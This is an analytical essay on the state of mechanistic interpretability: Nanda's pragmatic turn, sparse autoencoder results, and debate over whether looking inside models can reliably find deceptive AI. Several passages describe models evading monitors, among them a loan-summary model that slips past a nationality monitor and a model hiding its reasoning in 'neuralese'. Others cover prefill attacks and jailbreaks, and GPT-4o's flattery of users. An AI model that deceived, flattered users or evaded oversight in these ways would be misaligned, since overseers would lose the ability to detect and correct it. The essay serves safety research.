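Nanda's own essay describes a project that doesn't fit the limit well. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character. This led to concrete tests, such as whether holding it at a high value makes a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Nanda says the project might have gone nowhere if they had started by looking for proxy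 tasks. He thinks looser rules work for Lindsey's team because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new frontier models, where interesting findings are easier to come by. This is plausible, but it means that one of the groups he most admires doesn't follow his procedure very closely.

### Judging reverse-engineering by results

Nanda says ambitious work must be validated on tasks, a claim he calls "perhaps more controversial" than his others. His team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, largely by trying to lower their reconstruction error, the part of a model's activations that the autoencoders fail to reproduce. An error of zero would be fantastic but seems unrealistic, and nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error would let them do. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year.

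The toy network for dogs, cars and boats shows why the number is hard to interpret. Suppose that dogs and cars each appear in one picture in 20, and boats in only one in 2,000. A sparse autoencoder that found the first two directions but missed "boat" would leave only about 0.5% of the total squared activation unexplained, yet it would be useless for finding boats. If the missing direction instead represented a rare plan to deceive people, the autoencoder would miss the concept that mattered most despite its excellent score.

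This is a good argument against relying on reconstruction error, but it doesn't show that results on tasks are always a better measure. A task can test whether researchers find a mechanism that someone already knows about or suspects, but it can't easily test whether they have found everything, which they would need to do to support a claim that a model will never do something. If most of the benefit of reverse-engineering comes only when it is nearly complete, task results along the way could make it look worse than it is. But the results could be just as poor if it were never going to work, so its supporters would need some other way to tell the difference.

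Nanda tries to include research aimed at understanding by counting any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, provided that the subject matters for the larger goal. Researchers can predict what a small change to a prompt will do, or design an input that should fool the model if their account is right. They can also play an auditing game, in which they look for a hidden goal that others have trained into a model. So an ambitious researcher could meet his demand without building anything useful. They would still have to show that an explanation predicts something beyond the measurements it came from.

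### Whether cheap baselines crowd out understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a blog post from May 2026, argues against this compromise, in which researchers use interpretability tools but test whether some metric improves. It argues that working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but the results have to compete with baselines that don't require it. Over time, only research that beats the baselines survives, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works. The blogger thinks researchers should commit to either understanding the model or improving the metric.

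A team might spend six months studying how a model represents deception and build a detector that catches 85% of lies. Someone else might then build one in an afternoon that catches 86% by asking another model to read the transcripts. A company that needs a detector should use the second one. But if the field also uses this comparison to decide whether to continue the six-month project, it may lose an explanation that would have helped with later models.

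The blogger's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable text. The explanations may contain invented reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation. The blogger concludes that the method fails as an account of the model's mechanisms and might fail as a safety tool. These weaknesses are real, but the example doesn't show that competition with simple baselines caused them or has ended any promising research into mechanisms.

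Nanda had partly anticipated the worry. He says baselines are crucial when a project's contribution is a method, and matter less when it is an insight. But he thinks most of the safety-relevant contributions people can make today are methods, because insights about current models are seldom directly useful. If so, comparisons with baselines will determine whether most projects succeed, much as the blogger fears. The shutdown investigation is a mild example. Researchers answered its question so easily that nobody had a reason to learn how Gemini represents the conflict between its instructions.

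Other critics worry more about standards than about the choice of goal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that undisciplined pragmatism can mean claiming success on easy proxies while avoiding the harder question of whether results generalise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) endorses the pragmatic view that explanations are useful models rather than the one true algorithm, but calls for methodological safeguards. It points to psychology, where researchers responded to a wave of false positives by registering their hypotheses in advance and correcting for the number of tests they ran. Nanda similarly wants researchers to make predictions and try to break their own proxies, but his rules also let them choose a task after they have seen their results.

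### What followed the change

The team still makes tools for looking inside models. Three weeks after the essay, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a set of such tools for Google's open Gemma models. Its later research updates deal with more immediate questions. In one, the team reports that extremely simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in how two models behave. In another, it traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Nanda has also worked on a benchmark of 3,356 questions for tools that turn activations into text. Where researchers already know the right answer, it could be used to measure how often such tools get a model's intermediate steps wrong, which is one of the blogger's concerns.

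Reactions from other researchers varied. One commenter, apparently Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for changing course publicly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Hendrycks had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. Another commenter had moved away from mechanistic work almost a year earlier for similar reasons. A third thought more researchers should consider going into policy to gain time if there is too little for the real work.

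Bau accepts that there will be more work on detecting deception, which he considers the most pragmatic part of the field. But he thinks the most important research is the kind that improves people's own understanding, including by teaching them things that AI systems have learned and no human knew. A detector would contribute little to this if nobody understood why it worked.

The two approaches also overlap more than the debate suggests. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as its own research agenda, but the names under it include Lee Sharkey, the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models designed to be easier to interpret as a mixture of the two, because they use a practical design change to pursue the ambitious goal. Nanda sees some progress on such models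 but no sign that they will become cheap enough for frontier use.

The most useful disagreement in the comments on the essay was about which proxy tasks will still be informative when models are more capable. Nanda prefers problems that arise naturally in current frontier models, and worries that models with artificially trained flaws have quirks that won't generalise. A commenter thought artificial cases would often be more informative. In a prefill attack, for example, researchers write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works well today, but a more capable model might recognise the trick. The commenter suggested testing this now by teaching a model about prefill attacks, then comparing the attacks with methods that use the model's internals. Someone, apparently Nanda, replied that artificial models were acceptable for narrow tests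 like this one, but that a real model was still preferable wherever it offered a good proxy.

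## Whether looking inside can ever give reliable assurance

Looking inside a frontier model might one day make it much easier for its developer to decide whether it is safe to release. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects interpretability to become a reliable way to find most serious problems. Nanda thinks no current approach will be highly reliable for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but that looking inside and testing behaviour each add evidence. Stronger sceptics think reverse-engineering is the wrong way to study networks. Part of the disagreement is over how much assurance to require, since a method that usually finds problems could be very useful but still be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

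### Amodei's brain scan

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares the aim to a brain scan. Developers would give each model a check-up that is highly likely to find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and flaws that let users get round its safeguards. They would then treat the problems and scan the model again. Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years.

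Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right and the scan takes the full time, it will come three to nine years too late. He wants more people to work on interpretability, and hopes that export controls on chips will give the United States a lead of one or two years, part of which it could spend on making models easier to check. Even a full two-year lead would not close a three-year gap. But he thinks partial progress would still help, because every advance makes it easier to diagnose problems.

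Part of his optimism came from an auditing game at Anthropic in which multiple teams found the planted flaw, some using interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, while a developer with a new model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether it has a flaw.

Amodei also gave Anthropic a nearer goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It's hard to find any 2026 statement on whether the company still expects to meet it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, doesn't mention it. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic aimed by October to include interpretability findings in its assessments of model behavior and to validate its methods on intentionally misaligned models. On October 19 it reported that interpretability had become "an important part" of the assessments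 and that all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes about new models) included such evidence. It had done less testing with misaligned models than it intended, and it retired the broader goal that included these plans while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective. Anthropic therefore seems to use the tools routinely, but the roadmap gives no estimate of what share of problems they find, which is what the 2027 goal is about.

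### Nanda's doubts about high reliability

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), published shortly after Amodei's essay, criticises the argument, which Nanda used to accept, that a deceptive AI can easily fake what it says but not what it thinks, so people must look inside it to know whether to trust it. Nanda agrees that behaviour can mislead, but thinks the argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural evidence. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

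Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that current research will achieve this for superintelligence, though he isn't very confident and doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. His standard is much higher than Amodei's. A scan that caught 90% of problems would meet Anthropic's 2027 goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard, so both men could turn out to be right. Nanda later added a note that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly call interpretability the only reliable path.

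Nanda wants developers to combine imperfect methods that fail in different ways. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 10% get past both, so even a mediocre check halves the miss rate. If the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, it adds nothing. Cutting the miss rate from 20% to 0.1% would take eight such checks, all independent of one another, and a model capable of evading one might well evade several for the same reason.

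### The case that the programme is misdirected

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to about a paragraph. They suggest that if someone could, the model needn't have been so large. They also argue that any simplification loses rare cases, where the risks often lie.

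A paragraph is an unreasonably short limit for an explanation. Programmers maintain software that nobody could summarise in a paragraph, because they can look up the part they need. The point about rare cases is stronger, since it applies to incomplete explanations of any length.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability research's poor track record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but it vanished when they switched to another dataset. These examples show how easily plausible interpretations can mislead people. They are weaker evidence about what future methods could do, and saliency maps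 were never much of an attempt to explain mechanisms.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the circuits behind them. It still involves looking inside the model and has much the same reliability problem. Replying to a question about it under his post, Nanda said he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models.

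Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) objects more broadly, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, that people could probably achieve whatever they want from interpretability better without it, especially when the aim is to counter deception. He defended this view a month later in a debate with the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. He argued that deception might be so diffuse that no part of a model is deceptive. He also thought it would be easier to write a new program with language models' help that does what GPT-4 does than to turn GPT-4 itself into readable code.

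Bushnaq agreed that most published interpretability was "very, very bad", but blamed the choice of which parts to study. He compared studying single neurons to watching the transistors in a laptop and asking which one belongs to the web browser. He said researchers should first recover something like the program. He expects it to be much simpler than the weights because networks work on inputs that weren't in their training data, which a lookup table could not do.

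This is a good reason to expect a description shorter than the network's weights, but it could still be very long. If the best description of GPT-3 were a thousand times shorter than its 175 billion weights, it would still contain 175 million numbers. Bushnaq also accepts that some of the network is simply stored data, though he thinks people could separate that out.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, points out that critics who dismiss the whole field have to show that interpretability wouldn't noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. A record of disappointing methods doesn't show that, but it does make it harder to justify relying on the next method before others have tried to break it.

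### How a mechanism can stay hidden

Superposition can spread a feature over several layers as well as several neurons. Suppose a neuron in one layer responds to dogs and wolves and adds 1 to a running score for "dog". A neuron in the next layer responds to wolves and foxes and subtracts 1. After a ReLU, the score is 1 for a dog and 0 for a wolf or a fox. The network can tell dogs from wolves and foxes, but anyone who studies one layer at a time will find a dog-or-wolf neuron, a wolf-or-fox neuron and no dog detector. A mechanism for deceiving people could be just as hard to recognise from its parts. Researchers have built tools that look for features across layers, but these too reproduce only part of what the network computes.

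Self-repair can make an important component look harmless, because other components take over when researchers remove it. If either of two components is enough to produce a dangerous behaviour, removing one changes nothing. Researchers would have to remove both together to see the effect, and a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much the same after losing whole layers, so the problem may be common.

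Researchers can prevent compensation by holding every other component at its original activation while they ablate one. They then see what that component contributed on that input. But a backup that activates only when the main mechanism fails contributed nothing in the original run, so this test won't reveal it.

The long tail of messy heuristics is a problem because nobody knows how much of it matters for safety. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner part of a network, but says he can't be sure. If he is right, researchers could ignore much of the tail when looking for deception. But many small rules that each look harmless might together produce behavior that none of them suggests. Small changes to a task can also expose what an explanation has left out. In a 2023 study that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying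 the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components performed less well, which suggests that other parts of the model were involved too.

Recent models also spread their work over long chains of thought and repeated tool use. A language model runs its network once for each token it writes, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 10,000 runs, each of which depends on the text from earlier ones. Someone could explain exactly why the model chose one word without seeing how a plan had developed over the previous hour. An AI agent might also write half a plan into a file and return to it days later, so that no single run contains the whole plan. Web pages and other tool results bring in information that nobody could have predicted from the weights.

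Some of this makes inspection easier, because people can read notes and reasoning in plain English. Nanda thinks models probably need to write down intermediate steps when a task is at the limit of their ability. A commenter under his post, who works on AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model is scheming), thinks this may not last. The models that most need controlling might reason in "neuralese", internal states that pass from one step to the next without becoming words. Another commenter expects researchers could still interpret some neuralese.

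### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Researchers who think they have found a dangerous mechanism can strengthen or remove it, check that the behaviour changes as they predicted, and let others repeat the test. They can't run this test on a mechanism they haven't found, so ruling one out means accounting for the whole network and every input it might receive. In 2024 Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion concepts or more. If so, those features covered at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

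A clean result can still be good evidence if researchers know how often their method succeeds. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a scan catches 90% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the scan would have to catch about 99.1% of dangerous models. To be 95% confident that the scan is that sensitive, researchers would need to test it on about 330 dangerous models without a miss.

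Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an aim. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining opens the door, whereas a poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent will believe. It's often unclear whether a model is more like the dog or the poker player.

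One of their examples is a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. The model might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. If it was only a habit, a detector that looks for an intention to deceive would be correct not to flag it, even though the summaries are misleading.

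Prompting a model to play a liar raises a similar difficulty, because the model may only be following the script. Other prompts may change what the model believes, so that its false statement is honest. Smith and colleagues consider several remedies, such as training models to be deceptive or labelling examples from the chain of thought, and think these are valuable but probably insufficient on their own. Their objection also applies to methods that don't examine a model's internals, such as asking it whether it has just lied.

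Removing a danger is hard to confirm for similar reasons. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes an experiment by Bau's group that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model even gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But the edit had apparently added a very strong new association without deleting the old one. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". Nanda thinks that attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge also usually suppress it rather than delete it, and anyone with full control of a model can undo that fairly easily.

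A commenter under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested a way to avoid having to prove that nothing is hidden in a model. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Someone replied that they knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers had tried to explain. Another commenter, apparently Nanda, warned that the exact strengths of features could carry information nobody had noticed, and that pieces that make sense individually might behave unexpectedly in combination. He still thought the idea could plausibly help if it ever became practical.

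### Exact reruns and equal standards

Optimists often point out that neural networks are much easier to study than living things. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, who haven't given up despite having much less access to what they study.

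Researchers can change one part of a neural network and rerun it with everything else held the same, which they can't do with a human brain. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda gives the example of asking a model which sport Babe Ruth played, then running it again with one part of the network given the activations it would have had for Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge.

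Being able to rerun a network exactly is a real advantage over neuroscience, but a commenter on Nanda's post who has experience in neuroscience doubts that it solves the basic problems, which are much the same in both fields. Exact reruns are ideal for finding out why a model did something on a particular occasion, but researchers can't rerun situations that haven't happened yet. A network that uses tools is also no longer a closed system, so researchers have to record outside inputs such as web pages to replay what an agent did, and they can't record pages it hasn't seen yet.

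Potts doesn't think interpretability has yet come close to making AI safer. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, Potts would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

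Nanda replies that the demand for proof is a problem for every method. Behavioural testers can't try every input either, and a model may recognise their tests. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, says it is very hard to see a path to high confidence in a model's alignment without effective lie detection, because developers would otherwise have to trust that the model can't game their evaluations. But it also says that lie detection isn't yet good enough to use for developing aligned models.

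So it would be unfair to abandon interpretability because it can't prove that a model is safe. But the same reply weakens the case for prioritizing interpretability over other safety work, because that case often rested on the hope that it would be uniquely trustworthy. The commenter who works on AI control adds that a developer whose only evidence comes from a model's internals may struggle to convince anyone else that the model is scheming, and that interpretability doesn't obviously help people use a model safely once they know it schemes. Nanda thinks that people will have to refrain from building superintelligence, rely on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or deploy superintelligence without fully reliable safeguards.

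## What sparse autoencoders achieved and where they fell short

Much of the recent pessimism about reverse-engineering comes from experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They find many features that people recognise, but their dictionaries are incomplete and partly distorted. Simpler methods usually work better when researchers already know what they want to detect or change.

### How the method works

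An SAE takes the activations at one point in a model, a list of numbers x, and processes them in two stages. The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, which gives a strength for every entry in a dictionary and is zero for almost all of them. Each entry has a direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active entries in proportion to their strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a basic version that amounts to:

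z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and the SAE learns E, D, b and c during training. Each row of E determines when one entry becomes active, and the matching column of D is that entry's direction. Training tries to make the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct the activations from a dense mixture of entries that nobody could interpret.

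The sparsity penalty has side effects, as shown by the toy network that stores "dog", "car" and "boat" as three directions in two neurons. Suppose an SAE has found all three directions and λ is 0.2. For a picture of a dog, the total of error and penalty is (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is smallest when z is 0.9, so the SAE makes every dog 10% too weak. The problem is worse for a picture with a dog and a car. The total is at least 0.36 if the SAE uses both entries, but a single new entry for "dog and car" would lower it to 0.19. If the dictionary has room and the pair is common enough, training favours adding this entry, although the network has no such feature.

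Gao and colleagues removed the first problem with a variant called TopK. It keeps only the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone, so nothing pushes the remaining strengths down. Other researchers replaced the ReLU with a learned threshold for each entry (JumpReLU), or let the number of active entries vary between inputs while fixing the average (BatchTopK). Large dictionaries also tend to contain many entries that never activate. Only about 12 million of the 34 million entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary were in use. Gao and colleagues reduced the unused share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million entries.

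None of these changes removes the incentive to use fewer active entries, which also distorts categories. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE that learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" can represent a pig with one active entry instead of two. Researchers call this feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, describes how an entry for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who read a few hundred examples could easily label it "starts with S" without noticing the exceptions.

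### What 97% recovered can hide

Researchers often judge an SAE by replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction and letting the model carry on. They then measure the model's loss, which is its average surprise at the next token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next). "Loss recovered" compares the result with what happens when they set the activations to zero:

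loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and rises to 12 when zeros replace them. The SAE has recovered 9.7 of a possible 10, or 97%, but the typical probability the model gives to the right token has dropped from about 13.5% to 10%. If multiplying a model's training compute by ten lowers its loss by 0.3, this damage is equivalent to training the model with a tenth of the compute.

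The score is so high because setting the activations to zero damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. If zeroing them had raised the loss only to 5, the same reconstruction would have scored 90%.

Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-entry sparse autoencoder on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. It scored 98.2% on loss recovered, the usual measure. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. They proposed this compute comparison because they considered the usual measure misleading. Gao later wrote the essay defending the ambitious goal.

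The 10% figure is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show which abilities suffered. It also comes from one layer of a 2023 model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that a curve fitted their results better if they assumed some error would remain however large the dictionary grew. They suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise, which nobody would need to explain. If that part isn't noise, an explanation built on the dictionary leaves out something GPT-4 relies on.

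Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a sparse autoencoder had explained a network's activations. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could have one entry for every possible activation, with exactly one active at a time. That dictionary would reconstruct every activation without error while explaining nothing about them.

### Whether the entries are real features

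Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of its two versions, where some features were far more common than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. However, three of them found only 7–9% of the features, while TopK found 43%. The features they found were almost all common ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use SAEs to find rare, dangerous features.

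The same researchers then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on the standard tests, though they should have scored much worse if the tests measure whether an SAE has learned a model's features. They scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 on whether a language model could describe what activates an entry, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting known concepts with a few entries, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model's stored information.

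This means a good score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary matches the model, but it doesn't prove that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. In one of the handicapped versions, each direction could still move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, and the encoder could learn freely. With tens of thousands of directions, some random ones may also lie near something useful.

Researchers had hoped that a wider range of tests would help. Karvonen and colleagues ran eight tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight tests, including the one for absorption. This looked like real progress that the older scores had not captured.

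Some of that progress is now in doubt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the tests, which he had helped to create, and advises against using two of them at all. Matryoshka had done well on both. One trains a deliberately biased classifier, such as one that mixes up profession and gender, and checks whether deleting a few SAE entries removes the bias. At some settings the score fell as the SAE received more training, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues showed can score high even when most features are missing.

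### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to know whether SAEs were useful for tasks that matter to people outside interpretability. In results published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to use them to detect harmful user requests. They chose this task partly because they expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE entries should be less prone to this and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

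The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but only asked the model to count the words in it. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A probe using the single best SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 entries, the SAE probe did nearly as well as the ordinary one on familiar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted it would do better. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

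The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Performance fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the SAE trained on chat data. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information that made the probe robust, and a test on familiar data would hardly have shown the loss.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using a much broader set of probing tasks. According to Smith and colleagues, the study found that SAE probes performed better only rarely, mainly when many training labels were wrong and perhaps when there were few examples.

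Because of these and other negative results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team said it was not abandoning SAEs or calling them useless, but it no longer expected them to transform the field and suspected the field had invested too much in them. It also became less sure that its test was fair. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would give a poor detector, while the ordinary probe would succeed because it can combine thousands of weak clues.

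### Steering and the problem of labels

The largest comparison on steering was *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford (2025). It tested how well different methods could detect a concept in a text or make a model write about it, using 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models. Another language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The combined score is close to zero if an answer fails on any of the three.

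| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

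Difference in means, about the simplest steering vector there is, beat SAEs on both tasks. Researchers compute it by averaging the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. But the last two rows suggest that SAEs' poor detection score was due in large part to bad labels. The concepts came from descriptions that a language model had written for SAE entries, and many were shallow or wrong. When Wu and colleagues instead picked whichever entry best matched their labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Counting words did about as well at detection, so that task can't have been very demanding.

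Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that choosing better entries can fix steering too. They labeled SAE entries using tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then kept the 50 best matches between an entry and a tag. On several of the sites, these entries steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but they still didn't match prompting.

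This corrects AxBench by showing that some SAE entries do control what their labels describe. It is weaker as a comparison of methods, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, while the SAEs were scored on concepts chosen because an entry fitted them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering with SAEs controlled damage to the model and consider it mainly useful in research, for confirming that a label is right.

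Prompting will remain the better way to get a model to talk about baseball. That matters less for reverse-engineering, which aims to find out what a model is doing, including what it does without being asked.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probes and difference in means both need examples of the concept, so someone must already have thought of it. An SAE doesn't need such examples, and this is the best remaining argument for the method. This advantage is hard to test fairly, because any benchmark with a known answer lets researchers supply the examples that the other methods need.

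While preparing its own experiment, for example, the DeepMind team found that one of the SAE entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Every harmful prompt in the data was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by learning that questions are safe. The team fixed the data, and thought it might have missed the problem with ordinary probes alone. The ordinary probe's excellent result was therefore partly due to the SAE it was compared with.

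Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar success. In a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE entry classified the sentences about as accurately as the official labels did, because so many of the labels were wrong. But they could also find errors like these without an SAE, for example by running an ordinary probe over a large amount of text and reading the passages that activate it most. The SAE may still be quicker.

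SAEs also did better at detection itself in a few cases. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire reported that probes built on SAE features did well at spotting personal information in customer messages after training on synthetic ones, a task where generalisation matters a lot. Smith and colleagues mention Anthropic research on biological misuse in which SAE probes had a slight advantage, apparently because they could pick up evidence scattered through a long prompt. But Smith and colleagues add that Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage of this kind over probes that learn which parts of the prompt to weight most heavily.

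Google DeepMind still makes SAEs available for this kind of exploration. It included them in Gemma Scope 2, which it released in December 2025, nine months after its negative results. This fits the team's stated view that SAEs are worth having in a toolkit. Researchers can use an imperfect SAE to investigate an odd behaviour, as long as they check their findings by other means.

### How far the failures extend

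The results count against reverse-engineering to different degrees. The fact that sparse autoencoders lost to a probe at spotting harmful requests is fairly weak evidence, because even a correct and complete account of a model could lose in the same way if the model has no compact concept of harm. The damage to GPT-4, absorption and the missing rare features are more serious because they concern whether the dictionary is complete and accurate, as it would need to be for someone to rule out a dangerous mechanism.

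Even these failures are specific to one way of dividing a network into parts. Researchers reverse-engineered small networks, such as the one that learned modular addition, without an SAE. An SAE also decomposes only activations, while parameter decomposition splits up the weights. The SAE results don't show whether that will work.

Some of the faults may be fixable, too. In the simpler of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests, where all features were equally common, BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features while TopK recovered 99.9% of them, even though the two designs differ only in how they limit the number of active entries. Smith and colleagues say fundamental problems are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones, and they wanted future work to focus on understanding the limitations rather than on slightly improving reconstruction.

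They also raise the possibility that language models have no definite set of true concepts to find. If so, any method that aims at a complete list of features would face the same trouble, and the team was already pessimistic about close relatives of the SAE. It is not yet clear from the evidence whether SAEs fell short for this reason or because they were a poor choice of method. But SAEs were the main reason to think that reverse-engineering could move from toy networks to commercial models within a few years, and no other method has yet produced dictionaries on that scale. The number of interpretable features that SAEs have found is no longer a good reason to expect this soon.

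## How completely circuits have been explained, from small models to large ones

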